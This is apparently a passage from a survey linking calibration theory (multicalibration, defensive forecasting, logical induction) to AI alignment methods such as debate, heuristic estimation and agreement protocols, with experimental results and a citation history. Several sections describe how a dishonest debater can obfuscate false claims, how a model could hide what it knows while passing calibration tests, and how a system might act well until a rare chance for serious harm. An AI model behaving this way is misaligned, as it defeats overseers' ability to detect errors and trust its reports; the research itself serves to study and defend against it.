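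In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that calibrated forecasts exist despite this effect, but they didn't show how to find them efficiently. Perdomo (2025) gives a method for doing so in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*.

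The method applies to outcome performativity, where a forecast can affect a person's outcome but not the facts in their file. The outcome may depend on the file and the forecast in any way, including with sudden jumps, and the forecaster doesn't know what that relationship is. The forecasts have to be multicalibrated on the outcomes they helped bring about.

Perdomo's proof joins defensive forecasting to multicalibration. Perdomo runs an online forecaster such as K29 once through a sample of people, then turns it into a batch predictor by the standard method of picking one of its past forecasting rules at random for each new person. This works because people who react to forecasts can't cause larger errors than the opponents K29 already withstands. With 100 continuous tests and a million people, there is a 99% probability that every weighted error is at most about 0.022.

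Logical induction treats self-defeating forecasts in much the same way. Both methods produce forecasts near the threshold, where continuous tests can't detect the remaining error. But neither gives a rule for choosing among several forecasts that would each come true if made.

Suppose the chance that a bank fails always equals the published forecast p. Every forecast is then correct, and its average squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0 for forecasts of 0 and 1 and highest, at 0.25, for a forecast of 0.5. A forecaster who always says 0.5 therefore passes every test but has the highest average error of any available forecast. Perdomo proves that multicalibrated forecasts are stable, meaning that no rule in a comparison class would have had a lower squared error on the outcomes that actually followed. But they can be the worst possible choice when each alternative forecast is judged on the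 outcomes it would have caused.

Accuracy isn't enough to choose between the forecasts either, because 0 and 1 are equally accurate but one of them ruins the bank. Similarly, if a sentence is true exactly when its price is above 0.5, prices of 0 and 1 are both correct, and the logical induction criterion doesn't favour either. This matters for alignment because people might act on a powerful AI system's forecasts, and a system trained only for accuracy could learn to make forecasts that bring about predictable events.

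Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, deal with this by using a predictor that gives a separate probability for each possible decision about a person. A user with any loss function can then compare the decisions directly. They call the predictor a performative omnipredictor if it meets the omnipredictor requirement when each rule is judged by the outcomes its own decisions cause. They prove that a fairly small one always exists. Its size depends on the loss functions, the rules and the number of possible decisions, but not on how complicated the world is.

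A version of their example has two kinds of student and two teaching programmes. Students graduate with probability 0.8 in the programme that suits them and 0.2 in the other. If the school assigns programmes at random, the graduation rate is 0.5 for each kind of student and in each programme. A logistic regression that adds up separate effects of student and programme therefore predicts 0.5 for everyone, which doesn't help the school choose a programme for each student. A performative omnipredictor must correctly predict the average result of giving everyone the suitable programme, so its predictions must depend on the match between student and programme.

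To learn such a predictor, Kim and Perdomo need data from an experiment that assigns decisions at random. Ordinary records can be misleading. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) warns that when forecasts affect outcomes, naively retraining a model on those outcomes can make it worse. In the school example, at-risk students would usually graduate after a year of successful help, and a model retrained on that year's records might stop identifying such students as at risk.

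Logical induction leaves open how to reason about actions that a computer program doesn't take, and random assignment also gets around this problem. When a school tries both programmes on similar students, it learns what effect each would have had. But an AI system may face an important decision only once, and few people would want it to try dangerous actions at random. Kim and Perdomo's result, which uses outcome indistinguishability alone, seems most useful for repeated, low-stakes decisions. Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer have approached the problem of untaken actions differently, by extending ideas from logical induction to an agent's own choices.

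### Estimating what a network does without running it

If a neural network does something harmful on one input in a billion, testers need about a billion random inputs to expect to see it once. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, instead want to estimate how often such behaviour occurs by reasoning about the network's internal structure.

Mathematicians often make heuristic estimates. For example, if N is a billion, numbers near e^N have about a one in a billion chance of being prime, so there should be about 1,000 primes between e^N and e^N + 1000N, even if nobody can prove it. ARC wants a heuristic estimator, an algorithm that takes a mathematical expression and a list of arguments about it and returns a best guess based on those arguments.

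*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. Without any arguments, the estimator should return 20 × 4.5 = 90. Given a proof that the first of these digits is 5, it should return 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. Given proofs for all twenty digits, it should return the true sum, 78.

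They propose that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. In one version, its current estimate should equal its estimate of what it would output after seeing more arguments. Logical inductors have nearly the same property, since today's price comes to match today's expected value of a later price. But an estimator could satisfy the condition trivially, by treating questions about its own output as a special case. The condition also gives little guidance on how to handle simple expressions, because it always involves the estimator's own code.

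Their other version takes multiaccuracy, including the name, from research on algorithmic fairness. Draw an expression Y at random from some distribution, and let f(Y) be the estimate of its value. The estimate is accurate with respect to a predictor X if

average of (Y − f(Y)) × X = 0.

This is again a weighted error, with X as the weight. Suppose Y = 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent random numbers with average 0 and variance 1. The estimate 3b is right on average, and its error, 2a, is uncorrelated with it. But the error weighted by a, 2a × a, averages 2 instead of 0, so the estimate isn't accurate with respect to a. Adding 2a corrects it, just as a patch corrects a predictor that fails multiaccuracy.

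This version can be hard to compute when an estimator must combine several arguments. For one natural problem, the expected product of correlated normal variables, Christiano and colleagues show that combining just two partial estimates by exact linear regression is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT problem. They also give an algorithm that combines estimates approximately, but it can be very slow when the partial estimates nearly duplicate each other.

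Combining estimates accurately can also give absurd results. If a table has a 1 wherever a worker can do a job and a 0 elsewhere, its permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job. Christiano and colleagues start with three simple estimates of the permanent, based on the row totals, the column totals and the total of the whole table. Linear regression combines them accurately over tables of random numbers, but it can give a negative answer for a table without negative entries. For a three-by-three table with a single 1 and 0s elsewhere, it gives about −0.002. Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the whole-table estimate gives 0, the correct answer. That formula is never negative for tables without negative entries, but it doesn't satisfy the accuracy conditions.

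Christiano and colleagues conclude that accuracy is not an adequate condition, and they think its greatest limitation may be that the distribution is arbitrary. ARC wants to know about one particular network, but someone has to decide which other networks count as similar.

Logical induction doesn't require a distribution, but Christiano and colleagues explain that it doesn't suit their purpose either. A logical inductor gives more weight to methods that have done well so far, whereas they want an estimate that follows from the arguments supplied. They considered two of the theories and found neither sufficient, which is evidence that alignment researchers needed more than to hear about multicalibration.

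### Debates in which one side gives probabilities

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way to train systems on questions that people can't answer themselves. Two AI systems argue about an answer and a person judges the debate. For example, one system might write a large change to a program while the other looks for bugs. They narrow the dispute until the person only has to check one fact, such as which version of a software library is installed.

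In 2020 Beth Barnes described a weakness of debate called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into parts so that nobody can find which part is false. For example, a quick test can show that the product of two large primes isn't prime, but there is no known efficient way to find its factors. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows that the number isn't prime but has to guess which range contains a factor.

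Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, allow the honest debater to be uncertain. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives each one a probability. The prover picks a subclaim, states whether its probability is too low, too high or about right, and then breaks that subclaim down. This repeats until a person can judge the last subclaim. In the example, if one of the ten ranges contains a factor and neither system can tell which, the estimator gives each range a 10% chance, so the prover can't find a probability that is noticeably wrong.

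In each round the prover's reward is a constant times

s × (y − p),

where p is the estimator's earlier probability, and s is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". In the last round, y comes from the person's judgement. Before that, it comes from a random draw using the estimator's own probabilities for the next subclaims. In the terms of defensive forecasting, the prover is a Sceptic who can buy or sell one ticket.

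The prover also gets a small reward at the start if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover there is a somewhat larger estimator that keeps the prover's betting gains close to zero. Their proof explicitly uses outcome indistinguishability, with the prover as the distinguisher. That leaves the starting reward, which then depends on how often the prover is right.

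An honest prover must also be able to win, even if the estimator gives unreasonable probabilities. This requires the argument to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the main claim has at most a chance ρε of being wrong, for some fixed number ρ. Suppose 200 out of 300 studies find that a drug works. If 50 of those 200, chosen at random, are wrong, each has a 1/4 chance of being wrong and the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ is 4. A proof with ten steps is less stable. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, the proof could have a 10% chance, so ρ is 10.

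A low ρ makes training faster. Suppose each claim has ten subclaims and the debate goes down five levels. If an opponent picks subclaims at random, it takes about 100,000 debates to find one hidden flaw. With the new rules and a ρ of 4, about 1,000 debates give a useful training signal, ignoring constants. A chain of ten-step proofs gets no such speedup. However, the bound on the estimator's size contains the factor 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is 10. The estimator may therefore have to be largest when claims rest on many pieces of evidence, which is also when the method helps most.

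If no stable argument exists, an honest prover may lose, but a dishonest one still can't expect to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need stability to make the method useful, but not to make it safe. They show that when suitable arguments exist, a prover trained to do as well as possible against the estimator's best replies will answer almost all questions correctly. One can also tell from the prover's average reward whether training has succeeded. An earlier preprint defined stability differently and its main theorem was wrong, which the 2026 version corrects.

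This is the most direct use of these theories in alignment, though it uses only one of them. Its main gap is that the procedure for building the estimator needs the true answers, which could take exponential time to compute. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but training would have to find it some other way.

Defensive forecasting might help here, because K29 doesn't need the true answers in advance and works against an opponent who keeps changing strategy, as a prover does during training. The prover's bets may jump as the probabilities change, but the randomised version of K29* by Dwork and colleagues allows such jumps. It is less clear how to handle all 2^q combinations of true and false subclaims, or the early rounds, before a person has judged anything.

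### Agreement between people and models

A medical model may have been trained on far more cases than a doctor has treated, but the doctor can see how the patient reacts to touch. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) studies a conversation in which the two take turns giving a probability until they agree to within ε. They then learn the outcome, and the next day they discuss another patient.

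The main condition is conversation calibration. For example, the outcome must be 1 on about 70% of the days when, in a given round, the model replies 0.7 to the doctor's forecast of 0.3. The same must hold for all other pairs of forecasts and for the doctor's replies to the model. This is multicalibration with groups defined by the other party's last forecast. Perfectly rational people with correct starting beliefs satisfy it, and an ordinary algorithm can too. Collina and colleagues show how to modify any existing model to satisfy it without changing the model's first forecast.

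If both parties satisfy the condition, they can't disagree for long. On the days in the example, replacing 0.3 with 0.7 lowers the average squared error by 0.4², or 0.16. Every reply that differs from the previous forecast by at least ε lowers it by at least ε². The squared error starts at no more than 1, so on all but a fraction δ of days they must agree within

1/(ε²δ) rounds.

Scott Aaronson proved a bound of this kind in 2005 for perfectly rational people who share starting beliefs. Collina and colleagues obtain it without assuming anyone can do the calculations perfect rationality requires.

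The bound isn't very practical, because the doctor and the model might need 1,000 rounds to agree to within 0.1 on 90% of days. If they exchange recommended treatments instead of probabilities, the limit falls to 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds. Real conversations could be much shorter than either limit.

The more serious problem is that the two can agree without sharing what they know. Suppose one person sees a coin toss, another sees a second toss, and the question is whether the two coins match. Each person says 0.5, so they agree immediately and both are calibrated, although their observations together determine the answer. A model that deliberately hid what it had seen would also pass a test of agreement and calibration. Collina and colleagues guarantee that longer conversations make the forecasts more accurate, but here the conversation ends immediately.

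Their algorithm is also given the true outcome at the end of each day. A hospital can often provide that, but people most need help overseeing AI when they can't find out the truth themselves. The work draws on several kinds of calibration, including multicalibration and a version of outcome indistinguishability for decisions, but not on logical induction, which was designed for answers that arrive late or never.

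### What logical induction could offer in return

The self-trust theorems of logical induction suggest a way to test whether forecasts are multiaccurate before the outcomes are known, which is to compare them with the same forecaster's later forecasts. Suppose a bank forecasts the probability that each customer will repay a 30-year mortgage. If its forecasts for one neighbourhood rise by 0.05 on average during the first year, the first ones were probably too low.

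To turn this into a test for multiaccuracy, we can replace the outcome with next year's forecast p′ and require, for every group,

|average of p′ − p over the group| ≤ α.

If p₁ to p₃₀ are the forecasts from successive years, the error of the first one is

y − p₁ = (p₂ − p₁) + (p₃ − p₂) + … + (y − p₃₀).

If each of the thirty differences averages within 0.001 of zero in a group, the first forecasts are right on average to within 0.03. The bank can check all thirty differences within a year, using new mortgages for the first and mortgages that are about to end for the last. This assumes that new borrowers will later behave as earlier ones did.

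The last difference is essential, because a forecaster who never changes a forecast will pass all the other tests. Outside logical induction, reinforcement learning has long used a similar idea, called temporal-difference learning. The self-trust theorems hold only in the limit, so they don't give the bank a value for α.

ARC's first condition and every round of prover-estimator debate except the last make the same comparison between earlier and later forecasts. An estimator could be consistently wrong for most of a debate, but the reward grows by a factor of ρ each round, so an honest prover would win back more at the end than it had lost before. A shared theory of such comparisons might have helped both groups.

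Farina and Perdomo's algorithms for delayed outcomes already cover questions whose answers eventually arrive. When the answer never arrives, logical induction's bets on combinations of claims could help. Without anyone inspecting the code, they would expose a model whose probabilities for "this code is safe" and "this code isn't safe" don't add up to 1. Tests like this can catch careless or inconsistent answers, but they are weak against a model whose wrong answers are consistent with each other, such as one that gives "safe" 90% and "not safe" 10% when the code is unsafe.

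### Objections

**Calibrated beliefs do not make a system's goals good.** Kim and Perdomo's performative omnipredictor finds the best decisions both for a loss function that favours one outcome and for another that favours its opposite. It would serve someone who wanted students to fail just as well as someone who wanted them to graduate.

One reply is that people can use calibrated forecasts for oversight even if the forecasts contain no goals. In prover-estimator debate, the prover gets the highest reward by being right, whatever other goals it learned in training. This reply works for the answers, but a debate also produces a transcript. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that honest debaters who follow the rules can still disclose unwanted information in the transcript. A truthful argument might include someone's private data. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also list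 information hidden in subclaims as an open problem.

**A guarantee covers only the chosen tests.** Perdomo and Recht emphasise that defensive forecasting optimises whatever evaluation its user specifies. A system that deceives people would do so in a way nobody had thought to test. Logical induction addresses this by including every efficiently computable trader, but its guarantees then hold only in the limit, not by any given date.

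The answer is better in debate, because the tests are whatever the prover can compute. The estimator only has to withstand that prover, not every possible critic, but it has to improve if the prover becomes more capable. The last round depends on a person's judgement, so if people are consistently wrong about some type of claim, the best estimator will predict their mistakes, and no prover can expose the error.

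**Batch guarantees can fail when the population changes.** A predictor that was multicalibrated for last year's borrowers may be wrong about this year's. Kim and Perdomo's method can allow for some changes in advance by adding tests that give certain people more weight. If 10% of the students in the data are from rural areas, a weight of 10 covers a move to a district where all of them are. The bound on the predictor's size grows with the square of the largest weight, so it becomes 100 times larger. The added tests don't help if the new students are unlike any in the data, or if students start responding differently to the same programme.

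Online forecasters don't assume a fixed population, but they guarantee only averages over a long record. An average error of 0.001 over a million forecasts allows 1,000 of them to be completely wrong on the same test. That might be acceptable for loans or weather, but it is much less reassuring for an AI system that behaves well until it gets a rare chance to do serious harm, since one such occasion would hardly affect the average.

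ARC hopes to use heuristic estimators for this case. Christiano and colleagues describe a method called mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag an input if the network's output looks acceptable but arises for a different reason than it did in training. In principle, the method could flag the first such input, without waiting for a record of failures. It depends on a good heuristic estimator, which they haven't yet found.

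## Experiments with multicalibrated models

Researchers have tested multicalibration on trained models more than any other part of this theory. The proofs show that patching works with enough data, but not whether a real model needs it or whether a simpler correction would do as well.

There is some reason to expect little improvement from patching. Each patch lowers the average squared error, so if ordinary training has already made the error about as low as possible, almost nothing should be left to patch. Kosoy's optimal estimators pass every efficient test for the same reason. But ordinary training doesn't search through every efficient program, and it has only a limited sample to learn from.

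### Models that are already calibrated

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran the first large comparison. They used five tabular datasets, on subjects such as income, mortgages and medical visits, along with two text and two image datasets. For each dataset they chose 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as "Black women" or "married and over 60", each with at least 0.5% of the data.

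They trained models in the ordinary way and then tried to correct them with two multicalibration algorithms: the original patching method and a newer one that sets two learning algorithms against each other in a game. They also tried standard recalibration, which ignores groups. One such method, isotonic regression, replaces each forecast with a new one that fits held-out outcomes better, without reversing the order of any two forecasts.

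The main measure is the calibration error in the worst group. These are the results for a medical survey of about 11,000 people:

| Model | No correction | Isotonic regression | Patching | Game method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.076 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.104 | 0.090 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.155 |

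Neural networks and logistic regression are usually well calibrated, and neither multicalibration algorithm improved them significantly. The other two models are badly calibrated, and patching helped them a lot.

After patching, though, all six kinds of model had exactly the same group error and the same accuracy, 83.5%, compared with 86.4% for the uncorrected neural network. They probably match because the best setting gave all the training data to the patching algorithm and none to the original model, which would mean that patching replaced naive Bayes instead of repairing it.

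Hansen and colleagues conclude that multicalibration doesn't significantly help neural networks on tabular data. Their mortgage data look like an exception, since multicalibration lowered the worst-group error by 0.03 to 0.07 for neural networks and two other well-calibrated models. But the neural network's worst-group error was lowest only when they held back 40% of the training data for multicalibration, which reduced its accuracy by about 2%.

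Multicalibration did better on images and text, where patching lowered the worst-group error in five of six tests. In the best case, a model that detects cancer in tissue images, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. For a model that rates product reviews, patching lowered the error from 0.094 to 0.047, while isotonic regression lowered it only to 0.078. Isotonic regression did better for a model that detects toxic comments, lowering the error from 0.060 to 0.032, while patching lowered it to 0.043. The largest of these models had 90 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

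The algorithms were also hard to use. Hansen and colleagues ran them more than 45,000 times, and the best settings varied from one dataset and model to the next. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to rounding. A slice needs many people with the same forecast, so the algorithms repeatedly round forecasts to a limited set of values. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying ordinary recalibration first and checking whether the worst group's calibration is then good enough, which seems sensible because recalibration takes little computation.

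### Groups that nobody listed

Hansen and colleagues used only groups defined by simple attributes, because every imperfect model is miscalibrated on some group, such as the cases it gets wrong. They corrected and tested the models on the same groups, so their results don't show how a correction affects groups they left out.

Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *MCGrad*. Most of them work at Meta, where they found that many engineers struggled to say which groups needed protection. Users of their algorithm, also called MCGrad, list attributes such as age and country, and the algorithm looks for the groups itself.

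MCGrad uses boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether they are over 40, and adds a correction for each resulting category. Boosting builds many small trees in turn, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. MCGrad's trees can also sort by the original model's forecast, so a category might be "over 40, with a forecast above 0.7", which is a slice of a group.

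The corrections change the forecasts, which creates new slices that may have their own errors. MCGrad therefore starts another round with the new forecasts, and stops when the error on held-out data no longer falls. If the first round doesn't reduce that error, MCGrad leaves the model unchanged.

Tax and colleagues compared the methods on 11 public datasets, using logistic regression as the original model. They measured the error on a short list of groups, fewer than 15 per dataset, and then on a much larger set built from combinations of attributes. They gave the short list to the original patching algorithm and a newer tree-based method, but gave MCGrad only the attributes.

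| Method | Average reduction in error, listed groups | Average reduction in error, larger set |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 54% | 56% |
| Newer tree-based method | 51% | 12% |
| Original patching | 36% | 1.4% |
| Isotonic regression | 16% | 10% |

Patching the listed groups barely helped the unlisted ones, and on four datasets it increased the error on the larger set. MCGrad did about equally well on the listed groups and the larger set. The larger set contains only groups that can be defined by recorded attributes, so the experiment can't show what happens to groups that depend on unrecorded ones.

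These results conflict less with those of Hansen and colleagues than they appear to. Tax and colleagues divide each group's error by the amount that chance alone would produce, so the same error counts for more in a larger dataset. MCGrad reduced this measure by only 2.8% on the medical survey and 4% on a dataset of 30,000 credit card customers. The largest reduction, 93%, was on a dataset of 3.2 million people. With small samples, there may be little error that can be reliably detected or corrected.

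Logistic regression is also easy to improve on, because boosted trees can learn patterns that it can't. Some of the gain may therefore come from adding a better model. But the repeated rounds do matter. When Tax and colleagues stopped MCGrad after one round, the group error more than doubled on six of the 11 datasets.

Meta's own systems were a harder test, because 27 of the models already used boosted trees and a standard recalibration method called Platt scaling. Tax and colleagues replaced Platt scaling with MCGrad and compared the two versions on live traffic. MCGrad did significantly better on 24 of the 27, and Meta switched to it for those models. By 2025 Meta was using it on hundreds of models, which together made over a million forecasts per second, partly because it is fast. With 1,000 groups, MCGrad takes about 20 microseconds per forecast, while the original patching algorithm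 takes about 5,000.

On another Meta platform, Tax and colleagues tried MCGrad on 120 models, and it roughly halved the calibration error of the median model. But in the worst tenth of models the error rose by at least 7.6%, and by at least 26% in a later trial of 65 models. They traced most of the bad cases they investigated to engineers' mistakes, such as training and testing a model on different populations. MCGrad's check on held-out data can't detect such a mismatch, because the held-out data come from the training population.

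These production figures all measure overall accuracy and calibration. They show that a multicalibration algorithm can be worth using for ordinary commercial reasons, but they do not show how much the forecasts improved for particular groups of Meta's users.

### Confidence in language-model answers

Tax and colleagues didn't test MCGrad on text. Text has no column for age or country, so Hansen and colleagues defined groups by keyword. They grouped product reviews by words such as "book" or "tech", and online comments by words such as "Muslim" or "Black". This is simple, but it misses any text that discusses the same subject in other words.

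In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) tried two other ways of forming groups. In the first, they represented each question's meaning as a list of numbers and grouped questions with similar lists. In the second, they asked the language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it was about mathematics or was ambiguous, and each "yes" put the prompt in a group. The second method gives groups that people can understand, but it slows every forecast and depends on the model answering reliably.

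Detommaso and colleagues tried to forecast whether a language model's answer to a question is correct. They used six sets of questions and four models with up to 13 billion parameters, all far weaker than current ones. They asked each model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true" as the raw score. They then corrected the scores using answers already marked right or wrong.

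The original patching algorithm fitted chance patterns in the data, so the new version makes three changes. It uses larger slices, such as all forecasts up to 0.7 instead of only those near 0.7. It rescales the forecasts in a slice instead of shifting them by the same amount, and it stops when the error on held-out data no longer falls. The table gives average squared errors with groups of similar questions. "Plain rescaling" means fitting one curve to all the scores without groups.

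| Questions | Raw score | Plain rescaling | Original patching | Improved patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBench | 0.324 | 0.246 | 0.259 | 0.242 |
| MMLU | 0.305 | 0.228 | 0.252 | 0.225 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.261 | 0.236 | 0.252 | 0.236 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.476 | 0.204 | 0.305 | 0.202 |
| MathQA | 0.377 | 0.173 | 0.190 | 0.173 |
| TriviaQA | 0.280 | 0.201 | 0.208 | 0.197 |

The raw scores had a higher error on all six sets than always predicting 0.5, which would have given an error of 0.25. Most of the improvement came from plain rescaling, and using groups lowered the error by at most another 0.004. The original patching algorithm did worse than plain rescaling every time.

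On MathQA, the corrected scores were probably well calibrated but almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, like a forecast of 0.5 on the alternating sequence. They classified 77.8% of answers correctly as right or wrong, with an error of 0.173. If the models got about 22% of the questions right, calling every answer wrong would be just as accurate, and giving every answer the same 22% chance of being right would produce the same error (0.222 × 0.778 = 0.173).

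Using groups helped more consistently within individual subjects. Detommaso and colleagues formed groups from the model's yes-or-no answers, then checked calibration in 16 subjects from MMLU, a set of exam questions. Improved patching had a lower error than plain rescaling in all 16. In law, the typical gap between the forecast and the actual frequency fell from 0.36 to about 0.10 with plain rescaling and 0.09 with improved patching. The largest difference between the two methods was in security, where the gap was 0.19 with plain rescaling and 0.15 with improved patching. The algorithm did not use the official subject labels, so some of the benefit carried over to groups that nobody had listed, although questions like "is this about mathematics?" come close to naming the subject.

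All these corrections need examples with known outcomes, which are expensive if experts have to check each answer. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) studies how to measure and correct group errors with weak labels, which give only partial information about the true outcome. In tests on artificial data, where the researchers knew exactly how the weak labels related to the true ones, the error in its estimates shrank in proportion to 1/√n for n examples. People supervising an AI system often wouldn't know that relationship, particularly if they tended to make the same mistakes as the system.

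### Adversaries and unproved statements

None of these experiments includes an opponent who studies the forecasts and looks for cases where they fail. Detommaso and colleagues say their guarantees don't hold for prompts designed to mislead the model. In prover-estimator debate, the prover is trained to find the estimator's mistakes, so good results on ordinary exam questions are weak evidence that an estimator would withstand the prover. Online algorithms such as K29 have guarantees against such opponents, but these studies all corrected a model using a fixed set of examples and didn't update it afterwards.

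The experiments also don't involve statements that nobody can yet prove or refute, which logical induction is designed to handle. Logical induction has at least one working implementation, Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python*, a free package that accompanies a guide for software engineers. Its author chose simplicity over speed. The user supplies the traders and the sentences to treat as true, so the program doesn't have to work through a list of all efficient traders.

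The package's example makes two updates. After the first, "the sky is blue" has a price of 1 and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" has a price of 0, although the first sentence implies the second. A trader could sell a share of the first for a dollar, get a share of the second for nothing, and be at least a dollar ahead whatever colour the sky is. After the second update the prices are 0 and 1, which are consistent. The definition of a logical inductor allows early mistakes like the one after the first update.

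The example shows that the algorithm runs, but doesn't test whether its prices are good. Garrabrant and colleagues' question about a smaller version still has no answer. No published experiment appears to have given a logical inductor a useful set of simple traders and compared its forecasts with another method's, on mathematics or anything else.

The closest experiment with language models seems to be *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), which uses the idea of a sure profit to correct forecasts that contradict each other. If a model gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening, an algorithm called ArbitrageForecaster changes these to consistent forecasts of about 60% and 40%. It can apply several checks in turn, weighted so that later checks don't count for more than earlier ones.

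This resembles the trader that buys both φ and "not φ" when their prices add up to less than 1. But ArbitrageForecaster only removes contradictions among forecasts made at the same time. A logical inductor also has to learn from traders that bet on patterns in which sentences turn out to be true.

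## Who cited whom, and why the connection stayed weak

Kosoy's 2017 existence theorem covers both logical induction and defensive forecasting, and a 2024 algorithm connects defensive forecasting to multicalibration. Nobody appears to have published a theorem that directly connects logical induction to multicalibration. Reference lists show that people working on closely related mathematics often didn't cite each other.

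### The reference lists

The table compares six central papers. "Earlier calibration theory" means any work by Dawid, Foster, Vohra or Sandroni, and a dash marks a paper's own subject.

| Paper | Cites logical induction | Cites defensive forecasting | Cites earlier calibration theory | Cites multicalibration or outcome indistinguishability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016 | – | No | No | No |
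| Kosoy, 2017 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, 2017 | No | No | Yes | – |
| Dwork and colleagues, 2020 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dwork and colleagues, 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Perdomo and Recht, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Garrabrant and colleagues last revised their paper in December 2020, three years after multicalibration was introduced, and even that version has none of these links. None of its more than 110 references is also in the list of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, and only one is in the 2020 list of Dwork and colleagues. That one is a 2013 paper by Diederik Kingma and Max Welling about training neural networks, which has little to do with either theory.

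Kosoy, whose work MIRI funded, is the only author in the table to cite both logical induction and defensive forecasting, in a paper with just nine references. After 2024, a reader of that paper could have reached multicalibration in two steps, because Dwork and colleagues also build on the work of Vovk's group. Some alignment researchers were also aware of the link. In an online discussion of logical induction, one participant suggested crediting defensive forecasting as a historical precursor.

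Reference lists are good evidence of what authors credited, but not of everything they had read. Six lists also can't rule out a link in another paper, thesis or talk.

At least one later paper draws on both sides. In their 2024 work on heuristic estimators, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues discussed multiaccuracy and logical induction, but didn't try to derive one from the other.

### The relatives each group named

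Garrabrant and colleagues did look for related work. They wrote that their method "bears heavy resemblance" to a 2012 paper on prediction markets by Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock, and described their results as extending that idea to every sentence of a formal language.

The traders in the 2012 paper are Kelly bettors, who stake their money so as to make it grow as fast as possible if their beliefs are right. The market price is then the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. Suppose two bettors have 50 dollars each, and one gives an event a probability of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.4. The price is 0.6. If the event happens, each bettor's wealth is multiplied by their own probability divided by the price, so the first now has about 67 dollars and the second about 33. The next price is

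(67 × 0.8 + 33 × 0.4)/100 ≈ 0.67.

Someone who first thought the two bettors equally likely to be right, and then updated by Bayes' rule, would get the same number.

Like this market, logical induction treats probabilities as prices and gives successful traders more influence. But the price in this example always stays between 0.4 and 0.8 because it is an average of two fixed beliefs. In logical induction, a trader doesn't need a belief about the event, and the algorithm looks for prices at which the traders' combined orders can't gain. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer had published a way to find such a price for a single outcome in 2005. Defensive forecasting therefore seems closer to logical induction than the paper that "Logical Induction" singled out.

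Garrabrant and colleagues came close to the older work in several places. They list continuous trading as one of three main lessons of their framework, and suspect that it is a general way for limited reasoners to avoid paradoxes of self-reference. Vovk's group had already used continuity to guarantee that a safe forecast exists, and Levin had used it in 1976. Garrabrant and colleagues cite Levin, but for a 1970 paper with Alexander Zvonkin on universal prediction. They also prove theorems about calibration, but their only remark on its history is that it "dates back to Pascal, and perhaps farther".

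Among possible variations on logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues suggest hiding the prices from the traders and letting them sample truth values instead, with each sentence coming out true at the rate given by its probability. Outcome indistinguishability later used simulated outcomes of this kind. The suggestion takes up part of one sentence, and the traders would still be placing bets, so it isn't an early version of the later theory. But a complexity theorist who read it in 2020 might have recognised the idea.

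Hébert-Johnson and colleagues came to calibration through fairness. They credit its use as a fairness requirement to a 2017 paper by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan. For background from statistics and economics, they cite two works, including *Calibration with Many Checking Rules*, a 2003 paper by Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Rakesh Vohra that requires calibration on many sets of days at once. In 2020 Dwork and colleagues called that requirement the "moral equivalent" of multicalibration for infinite sequences.

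Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum worked on both the 2017 paper and, with two others, the 2020 paper. The 2017 paper already cited the 2003 work, but they didn't say in print how close it was to their own until 2020. Citing a work evidently isn't enough to establish a connection, so the gaps in the table can't fully explain why this one stayed weak.

### Timing and aims

Timing, the simplest explanation for the missing citations, accounts for only some of them. Logical induction came out in September 2016 and multicalibration about a year later, so neither group could have known of the other's work while developing its main idea. That explains why the first version of the logical induction paper doesn't cite multicalibration. But by then defensive forecasting was already eleven years old, Foster and Vohra's calibration theorem had been in print for eighteen years, and the boosting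 result that anticipated multiaccuracy was seven years old. Timing doesn't explain the missing citations in the other direction either, because logical induction had been public for four years when outcome indistinguishability appeared.

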